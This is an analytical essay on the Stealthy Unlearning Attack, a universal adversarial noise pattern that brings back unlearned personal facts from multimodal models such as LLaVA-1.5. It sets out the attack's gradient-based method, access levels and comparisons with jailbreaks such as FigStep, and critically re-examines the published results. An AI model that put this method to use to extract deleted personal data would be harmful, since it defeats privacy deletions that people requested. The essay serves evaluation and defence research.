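# Universal image noise that brings back unlearned content in multimodal models, and whether it can be detected in embeddings

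## How multimodal models read images, and how they are made to forget

A multimodal language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Developers train these models on very large collections of web material, some of it about private people, and a model can memorise such material and repeat it to anyone who supplies the right photograph. One response is unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it no longer gives chosen information, without retraining it from scratch. Critics suspect that unlearning hides facts more than it removes them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SUA*, supported that suspicion with the Stealthy Unlearning Attack (SUA), a single learned noise pattern that brought back some of the forgotten answers when they added it to photographs. Judging that result requires knowing how a model turns a photograph into an answer and what developers optimise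 when they make a model forget.

### From photograph to answer

The SUA paper's running example pairs a photograph of a man with the question "Where does he live?" The original model answers "New York City". Most of the paper's experiments use LLaVA-1.5, an open model made up of an image encoder, a projector and a language model.

The photograph goes to the image encoder first. LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced LLaVA-1.5, uses an input of 336 by 336 pixels, the highest resolution available for CLIP. Each pixel has three colour values, so the photograph is a list of 338,688 whole numbers from 0 to 255. CLIP divides the photograph into 576 squares, each 14 pixels wide, and turns each square into a list of 1,024 numbers that also reflects the rest of the photograph.

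Such a list is an embedding: the list of numbers into which a network turns an image or text, and on which its later layers work. Researchers usually compare two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which measures how closely they point the same way. For embeddings a and b it is

(a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

that is, multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the results, and divide by the product of the two lengths. The value is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. The lists (1, 2) and (2, 4) have a similarity of 1 although one is twice as long as the other, so the measure ignores size altogether.

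The language model cannot use CLIP's embeddings directly, because they have 1,024 numbers each and its own word embeddings have 4,096. The projector converts them to the larger size. *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) describes it as a two-layer network that goes from 1,024 numbers to 4,096 and then to 4,096 again. It outputs a row of 576 embeddings, each the same size as a word embedding. Zhang and colleagues measure cosine similarity at the projector's output.

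The language model, a 32-layer network called Vicuna, then receives the image and question embeddings as one sequence. It gives every word or word fragment in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. It uses these to pick the next word or fragment, appends it to the sequence, and repeats until the answer, "New York City", is complete.

The photograph doesn't show an address, so the answer depends on an association between the face and the city that the model learned in training and stores somewhere in its parameters. The model computes the logits from the pixel values using ordinary arithmetic at every step, so anyone who has the parameters can calculate how a slight change to any one pixel value would change the probability of "New York City". The text of a question can't be adjusted this finely because it consists of whole words from a fixed vocabulary.

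### The ideal deletion and its substitutes

Suppose the man asks the developer to delete his data. The examples the model should forget make up the forget set, and those it should still answer make up the retain set. The cleanest way to comply is to discard the model and train a new one on the retain set. The new model, called a retain-only model, is a reference model that never learned the facts in the forget set.

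Sarwar, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio*, define unlearning by this standard. Because training involves chance, even two retrainings produce slightly different models. The definition therefore compares distributions, and requires the models produced by unlearning to be distributed almost like those produced by retraining. A stricter version quantifies "almost" with two parameters, ε and δ. Under either procedure, the probability of any outcome must be at most e^ε times its probability under the other, plus δ. When ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions must be identical.

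On this definition, after a successful deletion the model should be right no more often than a retain-only model, which has to guess. It may still answer some questions correctly, since even a retain-only model may well say "New York City" because so many people live there.

Developers rarely retrain, because it is expensive. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* reports that LLaVA-1.5 took about 6 hours of pretraining and 20 hours of instruction tuning on eight A100 processors, but that training started from a finished CLIP and a finished Vicuna, which itself derives from Meta's Llama 2. If the man's photograph was in CLIP's training data, or his address in Llama 2's, the developer would have to retrain that model too, and then do it all again for the next person who asks.

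Unlearning methods instead fine-tune the existing model for a short while. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-MMUNLEARNING*, set out the common ones in a single notation. For a photograph with its question, x, and the correct answer, y, the loss is −log p(y | x), where p is the probability that the model gives to the whole answer. L(forget) is the average loss over the forget set, and L(retain) the average over the retain set. Ordinary training pushes losses down. Gradient difference minimises

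−L(forget) + λ · L(retain)

and the minus sign does the forgetting, since the way to make the first term small is to make the private answers unlikely. The second term rewards the model for still answering everything else, with λ setting its weight. (The SUA paper prints the forgetting term without its minus sign. Read literally, that objective would teach the model the private answers more thoroughly. Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench*, print the same term with the sign in place, and the unlearned models in the SUA paper did lose most of their answers, so this looks like a slip in the typesetting and not in the experiment.)

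Gradient difference has no natural stopping point. An answer with a probability of 90% has a loss of about 0.1, one with a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.6, and one with a probability of one in a million has a loss of 13.8. The objective therefore keeps rewarding further reductions long after the model has stopped giving the answer, and only the retain term limits the damage. Chen and colleagues also tried the method without that term, which is plain gradient ascent. On their scale for general usefulness, the model scored 0.421 before unlearning, 0.400 after gradient difference and 0.066 after gradient ascent.

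Negative preference optimization, or NPO, puts in a brake. It compares the current model with a frozen copy from before unlearning. Let r be the logarithm of the answer's probability now, minus the logarithm of its probability under the frozen copy. The objective is

−(2/β) · E[log σ(−β · r)]

where E averages over the forget set, β is a positive constant, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start r is zero, and NPO pushes the answer's probability down exactly as hard as gradient ascent does. Then the push fades. With β at 0.9, the value that Liu and colleagues used, it has dropped to about 3% of its initial strength by the time the answer is a hundred times less likely than before. So NPO rewards a model for making an answer much less likely than it was, with steeply diminishing returns. Chen and colleagues add the same retain term to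 it as in gradient difference. Liu and colleagues replace the frozen copy with a model fine-tuned on the retain set alone, which is a curious choice outside a benchmark, since a developer who has that model has no need to unlearn.

Both objectives score only the probability of particular answers to particular questions about particular photographs. A model can do well on that score while the association between face and city survives in some form. Neither objective specifies how the model should respond when the photograph is slightly different.

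### Invented people

Unlearning is hard to test on real people. A model's training data may include thousands of web pages about a celebrity, and nobody can say how the model would answer without them. Researchers therefore invent people and teach a model about them in one known fine-tuning step, so the model cannot have known the facts beforehand. This also makes it practical to train a retain-only model, by fine-tuning the same starting model on all the invented people except those in the forget set.

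MLLMU-Bench, Liu and colleagues' benchmark, contains 500 such people, along with 153 real celebrities used to test whether a model keeps the knowledge it should. An image generator produced the faces, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the biographies. One sample profile describes Lena Forsberg, an environmental scientist who was born in Stockholm, lives in Oslo and earns €62,000 a year. Each person comes with 14 questions, half with the photograph and half in text alone. The questions are multiple choice, free answer or fill in the blank. The forget set holds 5%, 10% or 15% of the invented people. A further test set shows the forgotten people in new poses and rewords the questions, to check whether a model has only stopped responding to the original versions.

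Liu and colleagues tried both objectives on LLaVA-1.5 with 5% of the people to forget. They measured the share of blanks that the model filled correctly, and had GPT-4o grade the factual accuracy of free answers from 1 to 10:

| Model | Blanks, forget set | Blanks, retain set | Free answers, forget set | Free answers, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 25.81% | 27.83% | 6.78 | 6.41 |
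| Gradient difference | 16.00% | 16.90% | 3.05 | 4.14 |
| NPO | 22.76% | 21.37% | 3.41 | 4.38 |

On free-answer questions, both methods lowered scores more on the forget set than on the retain set, as intended. On fill-in-the-blank questions, the retain set lost more. Gradient difference lowered scores by about 10 points on the forget set and 11 on the retain set, and NPO lowered them by 3 and 6. Some of the apparent forgetting is probably a general loss of ability.

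Invented people are also an imperfect control. GPT-4o wrote each biography from the picture and was told to match the year of birth to the person's apparent age, so a model that never saw the profile can still infer a few things from the face. When Chen and colleagues ran MLLMU-Bench with 10% of the people to be forgotten, their retain-only model filled in 12.50% of the forget set's blanks correctly, compared with 13.54% for the model trained on everyone. On multiple-choice questions, the two models scored 36.73% and 38.78%. In that set-up, at least, these two measures barely distinguish a model that learned the facts from one that did not.

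The second benchmark, CLEAR, adds face images to 200 fictitious authors from TOFU, an earlier text-only collection. *MMUnlearner* (2025), which introduces an unlearning method, reports that CLEAR has 3,770 questions with images and 4,000 without. It also found results less stable on CLEAR than on MLLMU-Bench, so it based most of its analysis on MLLMU-Bench.

### Noise with a purpose

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, usually too slight for people to notice, calculated to alter a model's output. For images, the usual limit is a pixel budget, the largest change allowed to any pixel value, written as a number out of 255. Zhang and colleagues set theirs at 12/255, or about 4.7% of the full range, so a colour value of 120 may end up anywhere between 108 and 132. The budget doesn't limit how many values change, so all 338,688 values can change at once.

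The standard way to find a good perturbation within a budget is projected gradient descent. It works like training, except that the parameters stay fixed and the image changes. The attacker adds some initial noise to the photograph, runs the model, and measures the loss on the desired answer. Calculating backwards through the network gives the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would reduce that loss. The attacker adjusts the noise slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, sets any noise value that exceeds the budget back to the limit (the "projected" part), and repeats the process.

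Noise made in this way for one photograph proves little about forgetting, because an attacker with enough freedom could steer a model towards "New York City" even if the model had never associated the man with the place. A universal perturbation, which is one fixed noise pattern added to many different images, is a stricter test. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced the idea in 2017, with single patterns that made image classifiers mislabel a wide range of photographs. The method is much the same as for one photograph, except that the attacker adjusts one shared pattern to reduce the total loss over many images. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Vision-Language Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Huang and Bai, 2024) points out that such a pattern then works on images that weren't used to make it, with no further training.

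SUA reverses the original purpose, since its pattern is meant to make the model answer correctly. The attacker needs the correct answers for the photographs used to learn the pattern, but not for those he later applies it to. Because the pattern is fixed, it cannot contain the home towns of people who weren't in the photographs used to make it. It might still make the model more likely to guess, which can be checked by trying the same attack on a retain-only model.

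How an attacker can look for such a pattern depends on his access to the model. With white-box access, he has the model's parameters and can calculate gradients with respect to the pixels, which projected gradient descent requires. With grey-box access, he can only submit images and questions and read the output logits, so he has to estimate the gradient from how the logits change when he slightly alters the image. With black-box access, he sees only text answers, like an ordinary chatbot user. Zhang and colleagues tested SUA with white-box and grey-box access, and list the black-box case as a limitation.

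## One noise pattern that recovers forgotten answers

In the white-box version of SUA, the attacker starts from a set of forgotten examples whose correct answers he knows, and looks for the one noise pattern, δ, that minimises

Σ −log p(y | x + δ)

within the pixel budget of 12/255. The sum runs over his examples. As before, x is a photograph with its question and y is the correct answer, and δ goes on the photograph only. Gradient difference raised these same losses by changing the parameters, and SUA lowers them again by changing the pixels.

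Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the best pattern is the one that makes all the correct answers jointly most likely. Raising one answer's probability from one in a million to 1% lowers the sum by 9.2, while raising another's from 10% to 90% lowers it by only 2.2. The search can therefore gain a lot from the answers that unlearning pushed down furthest, even if they only reach 1% and the model still doesn't give them.

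A noise pattern made for a single photograph can rely on anything peculiar to that photograph, but this stops working when the same pattern has to serve many photographs. If brightening one spot makes "New York City" more likely for the man's photograph and makes "lawyer" less likely for a woman's photograph by the same amount, the two effects cancel in the sum and the spot stays as it is. Noise builds up only where the same change helps most of the photographs. If each photograph's response is partly common to all and partly random, then summing over 600 photographs multiplies the common part by 600 but the random part by only about 24, the square root of 600.

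So the photographs need to have something in common for the pattern to act on. They all show faces, and the questions about them are of the same few kinds. The same unlearning also suppressed all the answers, and the type of fine-tuning it used may matter. Zhang and colleagues used LoRA with a rank of 8, which leaves a weight matrix as it was and adds a small correction to its output. The correction depends on only eight numbers computed from the matrix's input, which has thousands. If the suppression of all the forgotten answers depends on so few numbers per matrix, one pattern that shifts those numbers could weaken it for everyone at once. This is a conjecture, since Zhang and colleagues did not trace where in the network their pattern acts.

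### Forgetting half of the lessons

The main experiment used LLaVA-1.5-7B and MLLMU-Bench. Zhang and colleagues first trained the model on 2,400 samples about the benchmark's fictional people, then applied gradient difference or NPO to make it forget 1,200 of those samples and keep the rest. The benchmark's standard version removes only 5% to 15% of the people, so this much larger deletion may have done more damage. They learned the noise pattern from 600 of the forgotten samples and tested it on the other 600. On CLEAR, the forget and retain sets had 1,000 samples each, and they used 500 of the forget samples to learn the pattern and 500 to test it. They also ran the MLLMU-Bench experiment on Idefics2-8B, an open model from Hugging Face with a different image encoder and language model.

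Zhang and colleagues describe the test images as unseen. MLLMU-Bench has one portrait per profile, so its unseen images should show unseen people. CLEAR has several pictures of each author, so the same author could appear on both sides of the split. The MLLMU-Bench portraits are also very alike. According to Liu and colleagues, they all come from ThisPersonDoesNotExist, a site that shows faces made by the image generator StyleGAN. These faces are usually centred in the frame, so a fixed pattern falls on roughly the same features each time. Casual photos, where the position of the face varies more, would be a harder test of universality.

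Two example conversations show what the attack does. In one, the user asks which hobby goes with a woman in a photograph, and the correct answer is painting. The unlearned model outputs dashes endlessly, but with the noise added, it replies that she "is skilled in painting techniques". In the other, the user asks where a man studied. The unlearned model answers in a normal sentence but wrongly names the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. With the noise, it correctly names the University of Edinburgh. The pictures look almost identical with and without the noise.

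The dashes are what one might expect from gradient difference, which keeps penalising the correct answer long after the model has stopped giving it. In the first example, the noise therefore had to restore both the model's ability to write a sentence and its access to the word "painting", the woman's hobby, whereas in the second only the fact was missing.

### How much came back

Zhang and colleagues scored the models in four ways. They measured fill-in accuracy by showing the model the photograph and having it complete a sentence about, say, the person's job or home address, counting only exact matches. (Liu and colleagues supply the person's name in their version of this task, which is one reason their scores differ from the ones below.) GPT-4o graded the factuality of free answers from 0 (nonsensical, irrelevant or completely incorrect) to 4 (fully correct). The other two measures, ROUGE-L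 and BLEU, compare an answer's wording with that of a reference answer. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that both contain in the same order, and BLEU counts shorter runs of matching words.

The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The last column divides the gain from the noise by the loss from unlearning. The ratio for NPO uses the same original model as the ratio for gradient difference.

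| Experiment | Measure | Before unlearning | After unlearning | With SUA noise | Share of loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLLMU-Bench, gradient difference | Fill-in accuracy | 56.00% | 3.67% | 20.67% | 32% |
| | Factuality | 2.62 | 0.56 | 2.05 | 72% |
| | ROUGE-L | 0.476 | 0.142 | 0.308 | 50% |
| | BLEU | 0.249 | 0.032 | 0.145 | 52% |
| MLLMU-Bench, NPO | Fill-in accuracy | 56.00% | 7.33% | 22.23% | 31% |
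| | Factuality | 2.62 | 0.51 | 1.69 | 56% |
| | ROUGE-L | 0.476 | 0.124 | 0.440 | 90% |
| | BLEU | 0.249 | 0.059 | 0.213 | 81% |
| CLEAR, gradient difference | Factuality | 3.22 | 0.40 | 1.72 | 47% |
| | ROUGE-L | 0.858 | 0.101 | 0.315 | 28% |
| | BLEU | 0.750 | 0.066 | 0.232 | 24% |

The fill-in percentages in the main experiment correspond to 336 correct blanks out of 600 before unlearning, 22 afterwards, and 124 with the noise. On Idefics2-8B, the noise raised accuracy from 5.33% to 23.50% and factuality from 0.77 to 1.83. Zhang and colleagues give no scores for that model before unlearning, so the share of lost performance it regained is unknown. All these figures are for the complete white-box attack, whose objective includes two more terms meant to help the noise survive denoising and avoid detection. The gains were much smaller with grey-box access.

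The noise improved every score in every experiment. How much it recovered is much less clear, because the estimates run from 24% to 90%.

Accuracy and factuality disagree partly because they are graded differently. Accuracy counts only exact matches, while GPT-4o's grading instructions allow 2 points for a partly correct answer and 1 for an answer with major errors. A model that stops producing dashes and starts producing ordinary wrong answers can therefore gain factuality points. If the noise had only raised every answer to a score of 1, average factuality would have risen from 0.56 to 1, which is 21% of what unlearning took away. The original model also averaged only 2.62 out of 4, so there was less to recover by this measure.

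The overlap measures are even more sensitive to fluency. ROUGE-L is twice the number of words the two answers share in the same order, divided by the total number of words in both. In the example about the man's university, the reference answer has 7 words. The wrong answer has 11 words and shares five ("the individual attended the ... of"), so it scores 0.56. The correct answer has 12 words and shares six, so it scores 0.63. Naming the wrong university barely lowers the score, and the wrong answer still scores above the original model's average of 0.476. A row of dashes scores zero. This sensitivity to fluency may be why, after NPO, the noise regained 90% of the lost ROUGE-L score but only 31% of the lost accuracy. The noise seems to have restored the form of the answers more fully than their content.

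However, Chen and colleagues found that the overlap measures are good at distinguishing models that have learned a set of facts from models that haven't. They trained one group of models on the facts in MLLMU-Bench and a matched group without them, then calculated for each measure the chance that a model from the first group would outscore one from the second. This chance is 0.5 for an uninformative measure and 1 for a perfect one. It was 0.910 for BLEU and 0.870 for ROUGE-L, but only 0.626 for fill-in accuracy. Their 13 measures did not include a GPT-4o factuality score, which is the kind of measure behind the 72%.

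Their result does not transfer easily to SUA, however. Their two groups of models were presumably about equally fluent, so a difference in overlap pointed to a difference in knowledge. That does not hold for an unlearned model that prints dashes. Fill-in accuracy also behaved differently. In their set-up, a model trained on everyone filled in hardly more blanks than a retain-only model, whereas in the SUA experiment accuracy fell from 56% to under 4%. The fill-in figure of about a third looks safest for estimating how many facts came back, because a fluent wrong answer gets no credit. It is also nearly the same for both unlearning methods.

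### Cheaper ways to ask

An unlearned model might give up its answers to much simpler tricks, in which case a carefully computed pattern would add little. Zhang and colleagues tried several on the model unlearned with gradient difference. They tested some of them on the retain set too:

| Attack | Fill-in accuracy, forget set | Factuality, forget set | Fill-in accuracy, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
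| None | 3.67% | 0.56 | 26.33% |
| Random noise | 4.33% | 0.58 | 20.08% |
| Sampling, best of six | 4.17% | 0.70 | 26.67% |
| Paraphrase, best of six | 4.67% | 0.74 | 27.17% |
| FigStep | 5.83% | 1.02 | 21.67% |
| Optimised text | 7.17% | 0.97 | not reported |
| SUA | 20.67% | 2.05 | 28.67% |
| SUA with optimised text | 21.33% | 2.20 | not reported |

SUA gained 102 extra correct blanks out of 600. Random noise, sampling and paraphrasing gained between three and six, but chance alone can easily move a score of this size by a percentage point, or six blanks.

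The tests of sampling and paraphrasing were also generous. In the sampling attack, the model answered each question six times with some randomness, and only the best answer counted. The paraphrasing attack did the same with six rewordings of the question. A real attacker would not know which of the six answers to pick. Sampling probably failed because the model chose each word at random from only the most likely words, which together make up 90% of the probability. Gradient difference makes the correct answers so unlikely that they can easily fall outside that 90%, and then no number of tries will produce them.

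FigStep is a jailbreak, a trick for getting a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse, that writes the instruction into the image as text. It was usually the best of the simple attacks, reaching 11.17% after NPO and 9.17% on Idefics2-8B, but it recovered far less than SUA. A jailbreak should have done better if the unlearned model had the answer ready and merely declined to give it, which suggests that "hidden" does not just mean "refused". The example conversations contain no refusals either, and the model that names the Massachusetts Institute of Technology appears to be answering the question.

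The comparison with random noise doesn't isolate the effect of SUA's design, because the experiment also changed the strength of the noise. Zhang and colleagues drew the random values from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4/255, so about two thirds had a magnitude below 4/255 and only about one in 370 exceeded 12/255. SUA could set every value to the full 12/255, so its pattern could be three times as strong as the random one. A fairer control would shuffle the values of the finished SUA pattern, which would destroy its design but keep its strength.

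The design would plausibly still matter. On the retain set, the weaker random noise lowered accuracy from 26.33% to 20.08%, so stronger random noise would probably have hurt the model more. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities* offers some support from much simpler models.

The benchmark *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) includes tests on ResNet-18, a small image classifier, with changes of up to 8/255 to each pixel value. Optimised changes aimed at the correct output tended to reveal more leftover knowledge than static ones. After NPO, however, even the weak random noise raised LLaVA's accuracy from 7.33% to 9.67% and regained 17% of the lost ROUGE-L score. Some of that forgetting may be so fragile that almost any disturbance affects it.

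For the optimised text, Zhang and colleagues used gradients to choose ten words or word fragments to append to the question. This nearly doubled accuracy, to 7.17%. They conclude that images have more influence than text in these models, but the image attack also had far more possible changes to choose from. Ten fragments from a vocabulary of 32,000 allow about 10^45 combinations. For an image with 338,688 colour values, each adjustable by up to 12 in either direction, the number of possible patterns has more than 470,000 digits. Optimising text and noise together gave 21.33%, or four more correct blanks than the noise alone. *Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs* (2025), which introduced its own benchmark, also found attacks that combine image and text stronger than attacks on either alone.

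### One photograph is enough

Zhang and colleagues expected to need many forgotten examples to learn a pattern that works on new photographs. They repeated the attack with 1, 5, 10, 50 and 100 training samples instead of 600, and reported that even 1, 5 or 10 were enough for a very effective pattern.

 

The pattern made from one photograph also worked on others, which suggests that summing over many photographs isn't what makes it universal. With only one photograph, there was no summing to cancel out that picture's peculiarities, so the search could have exploited them. Apparently the easiest way to bring back one forgotten answer already relies on something the forgotten examples share. Knowing the facts about one deleted person may therefore be enough for an attacker to target the others.

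The retain set helps narrow down what the shared element is, because the noise only slightly improved answers about remembered people. Accuracy on the retain set rose from 26.33% to 28.67% and factuality from 2.56 to 2.58, while accuracy on the forget set rose by 17 points. This suggests that the noise doesn't simply make the model better at answering questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the pattern acts partly like an extra instruction in the prompt and makes the model follow the question more closely.

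By the fill-in measure, the gain on the retain set was small even though unlearning had also damaged the model's answers there. No retain-set score has been published for the original model, but it learned both sets in the same way, so it probably filled about 56% of the blanks in each. On that assumption, unlearning accidentally lowered the retain-set score by some 30 points, and the noise recovered about 8% of that loss, compared with 32% of the loss on the forget set. The pattern would then be undoing the deliberate forgetting much more than the accidental damage. The factuality scores complicate this, because 2.56 on the retain set is close to the original model's 2.62 on the forget set, which suggests there was little accidental damage to repair.

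### The case that the facts are still there

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the forgotten knowledge is hidden in the models rather than erased, and that its return is "not accidental but systematic". The strongest argument for this is that the 102 additional correct answers must have come from the parameters. A fixed pattern cannot supply them, and where someone studied, for example, is not in the portrait or the question. On this view, the association between the face and the fact survived unlearning, which only made the model less likely to follow its usual route to the fact, and the noise reopens that route. The result with a single training photograph strengthens the argument, because one known answer contains almost nothing about several hundred other people.

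The facts could plausibly survive unlearning, since fine-tuning can satisfy either unlearning objective by adding a small correction to parameters that still encode them. The same pattern of recovery appeared across two models, two unlearning methods and two sets of invented people, which suggests that the weakness isn't specific to one set-up.

Unlearned facts can also return in text-only models. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, describes work in which forgotten facts returned after a little fine-tuning on related but harmless data, or on independent facts. It also cites evidence that unlearning by fine-tuning mostly changes how the last stages of the network produce output and leaves the stored knowledge in place. *KUDA* (2026), which proposes an unlearning method, says that fine-tuning the model on the retain set or quantizing it (rounding its parameters to a lower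 precision) can also bring facts back without access to the forget set.

Quantization, which rounds a model's parameters, is perhaps the cleanest evidence that unlearned facts remain in the model. Noise and fine-tuning both involve a search or new data, so a sceptic can ask whether the answers came in that way. Rounding adds no information about anyone, so if a fact comes back afterward, it must have been in the parameters already, and the changes that suppressed it must have been small enough for rounding to disturb.

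*POPS* (2026) also reports recovering unlearned answers on the same benchmark, but it fine-tunes the unlearned LLaVA model instead of altering the photographs. The attack worked against three common unlearning methods, including gradient ascent and gradient difference. On a model unlearned with gradient ascent, it came very close to the result of fine-tuning on the true answers.

Some of the 102 answers may be lucky guesses rather than recovered knowledge. A model that prints dashes gets even easily guessed blanks wrong, so noise that restores normal sentences would also restore lucky guesses, such as painting for a hobby. *SoK* warns that one optimised attack on text models is powerful enough to produce knowledge that a model has never seen. Zhang and colleagues did not run their attack on a retain-only model, so their results cannot show how many of the 102 answers a model without the facts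 would also have given.

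## The same attack on a model that never learned the facts

Chen and colleagues ran SUA on a retain-only model as part of their audit of ten unlearning methods. They used MLLMU-Bench with 10% of the people in the forget set. Besides the ten unlearned models and the retain-only model, they attacked a second reference model that had learned the facts about everyone and unlearned nothing.

Their version of the attack has the same objective as the original. That objective depends on the attacked model's own probabilities, so each model presumably got its own noise pattern. With the retain-only model, the attacker supplies true answers about some people the model never learned about and checks whether the noise brings out true answers about other such people.

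The published scores measure resistance, which is 1 minus the attack's success rate. All twelve are multiples of 1/48, allowing for rounding, so there were probably 48 test questions. The table assumes this number to convert the scores for the reference models and three of the methods into counts. The last column gives 95% Wilson confidence intervals.

| Model | Resistance | Success rate | Successes out of 48 | 95% interval |
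|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the facts | 0.292 | 70.8% | 34 | 57% to 82% |
| Retain-only | 0.438 | 56.2% | 27 | 42% to 69% |
| NPO | 0.458 | 54.2% | 26 | 40% to 67% |
| Gradient difference | 0.646 | 35.4% | 17 | 23% to 50% |
| Gradient ascent | 1.000 | 0% | 0 | 0% to 7% |

Success rates for the other seven methods ranged from 41.7% to 70.8%. The perfect resistance after gradient ascent means little, because that method wrecked the model. Even without noise, the model got every fill-in and multiple-choice question about the forgotten people wrong, and it scored zero on six of seven general tests.

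### What 56.2% implies

The retain-only model never learned the facts, yet the attack succeeded on more than half of the questions. A success is therefore weak evidence that a model once learned the answer. A success was only 34/27, or about 1.26, times as likely on the trained model as on the retain-only model. If there is initially a 50% chance that a model learned the facts, seeing one success raises it to only 56%.

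If the retain-only model is the standard for good forgetting, NPO met it here, since the attack succeeded 26 times on NPO and 27 times on the retain-only model. Without that comparison, NPO's 54.2% success rate would have looked like a serious leak. Five of the ten methods had lower rates than the retain-only model.

The trained model's result is also odd. This model had not unlearned anything, so there was no suppression for the noise to undo. Without noise, it filled 13.54% of the blanks and answered 38.78% of the multiple-choice questions, both far below 70.8%. The noise apparently does something besides reversing unlearning.

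The audit's other attacks also sometimes succeeded on the retain-only model, which never learned the facts. The FigStep jailbreak succeeded on 14% of questions with the trained model and 7% with the retain-only model. Plain-text jailbreaks succeeded on 26.0% and 20.3%, and swapping the photograph for a different image with the same relevant content succeeded on 31.2% and 33.3%. SUA differs from these attacks more in its high success rates on both models than in the gap between them.

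### How far 48 questions can go

The trained model leads the retain-only model by seven questions, or 14.6 percentage points. Treating the two results as independent samples gives a 95% interval for the difference of about −4 to 34 points, which includes zero. If the true rates were 70.8% and 56.2%, an experiment would need about 170 questions per model for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. The two models presumably answered the same 48 questions, so a question-by-question comparison could be more precise, but the published table has only totals.

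It is also unclear what counts as a success. Chen and colleagues name two measures for SUA, "mean answerability" and "paired recovery". The first presumably counts all correct answers, and the second only correct answers to questions the model got wrong before the noise was added. They don't say which measure the published scores use, or whether the questions were fill-in or multiple choice.

All twelve scores fit a denominator of 48, so the rates are probably shares of all the test questions. If they covered only the questions a model got wrong without noise, the denominator would differ between models, because the models get different numbers wrong. The successes may include answers that were already correct without noise.

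The audit's ordinary scores on the forget set are multiples of 1/96 for fill-in questions and 1/245 for multiple-choice questions. Since 48 is half of 96, Chen and colleagues may have used half of the fill-in questions to learn the noise and the other half to test it. This is only a guess, and the question format matters a lot. The next table assumes that answers already correct count as successes. It uses each model's ordinary score in each format to estimate how many of the 48 the model would have got right without noise, and subtracts that number.

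| Model | Correct with noise | Already correct, if fill-in | Gain | Already correct, if multiple choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the facts | 34 | 6 | 28 | 19 | 15 |
| Retain-only | 27 | 6 | 21 | 18 | 9 |
| NPO | 26 | 6 | 20 | 15 | 11 |
| Gradient difference | 17 | 4 | 13 | 2 | 15 |

The noise helped the gradient difference model less than the retain-only model if the questions were fill-in, but more if they were multiple choice, which would strengthen the case for hidden knowledge. If they were fill-in, the retain-only model, which never learned the facts, would have implausibly gone from 6 exact answers to 27 about people it knows only from their portraits. That would suggest lenient marking, or some overlap between the questions used to learn the noise and those used to test it.

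### How little there was to recover

A test for hidden knowledge requires a model that once had the knowledge. On the audit's ordinary fill-in questions, the trained model filled 13 of 96 blanks correctly, and the retain-only model filled 12. When the questions were reworded and the people were shown in new poses, the retain-only model did better than the trained model, with 13.54% against 11.46% on blanks and 40.41% against 27.35% on multiple choice.

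The audit's model seems to have learned much less than the models in other experiments. Liu and colleagues' trained model filled 26.97% of the blanks on the same benchmark with the same 10% split, and the original model in Zhang and colleagues' experiment filled 56%. The prompts differ, so these figures aren't strictly comparable.

The trained model was also weaker in general. Both reference models had learned the facts about the retained people, but the trained model correctly filled 8.04% of the blanks in questions about them, while the retain-only model filled 16.52%. On multiple-choice questions about real celebrities, the trained model scored 29.90% and the retain-only model 50.91%. Some of the retain-only model's 56.2% may therefore come from being better at answering questions in general, in which case the facts contributed more than the 14.6-point gap.

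One measure does show that the trained model learned something. On average, it gave the correct answers a probability of 0.499, against 0.254 for the retain-only model. Knowledge can raise an answer's probability without making it the answer the model gives, and noise that raises the probability a bit further could then make the model give that answer. The audit therefore does not rule out stored knowledge, but it does show that the attack can score highly without any.

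### Memory, guesswork, repair and leakage

At least four things could have produced the 102 extra correct answers in the original experiment. The model may still have contained the facts. The noise may have made the model guess common answers, or it may have repaired output that unlearning had broken. Information about the test people may also have leaked into the noise because they were in the attack's training set too. All four can operate at once, but two of Zhang and colleagues' side results help to separate them. A noise pattern learned from a single photograph also worked, and the full pattern raised accuracy on the retained people by only 2.3 points.

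Leakage is the easiest to check, at least in principle. The test images should show people who don't appear in the training images, but Zhang and colleagues say only that they used 600 samples for training and 600 for testing, not whether they kept each person's samples together. The forget and retain sets together hold 2,400 samples and the benchmark has 500 invented people, so there are nearly five samples per person. If each person had five samples, divided at random between the two halves, only about one test sample in sixteen would be about someone absent from the training half.

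Such overlap could help the attack directly. Liu and colleagues' free-answer and fill-in questions both ask about things like home and employment, so the attack could learn from "What is her job?" and then be tested on a blank for the same woman's job. The results for the retained people cannot rule this out, because none of them were in the attack's training set, so the noise should also do little for them if leakage explains its effect.

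Leakage is nearly ruled out in the single-photograph experiment. A pattern learned from one sample could contain information about only one person, who accounts for a handful of the test questions at most, so leakage can't explain why the pattern worked on the other questions. Leakage could still have added some answers to the main result.

Repair is harder to dismiss, because a model that prints dashes misses even the easy blanks. The audit's retain-only model gives a rough idea of how many blanks are easy. Without noise, it filled 12.50% of its blanks, which would be 75 out of 600. The unlearned model in Zhang and colleagues' experiment filled 22, so it did much worse than a model that never learned the facts about these people.

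Restoring the unlearned model only to the level of a fluent model that never learned the facts would therefore add about 53 correct blanks, so roughly half of the 102 apparently recovered might require no memory of the facts. This estimate is rough because it combines models from two laboratories and possibly two kinds of prompt.

Both side results are consistent with the noise repairing damaged output. If unlearning broke the output in the same way for all the forgotten people, one photograph could be enough to find the fix. The fix would also do little for answers about retained people if those were mostly intact. One of the two published examples fits less well, because the noise corrected a fluent but wrong answer about a man's university. We can't tell from a single example chosen for a paper how common such corrections were.

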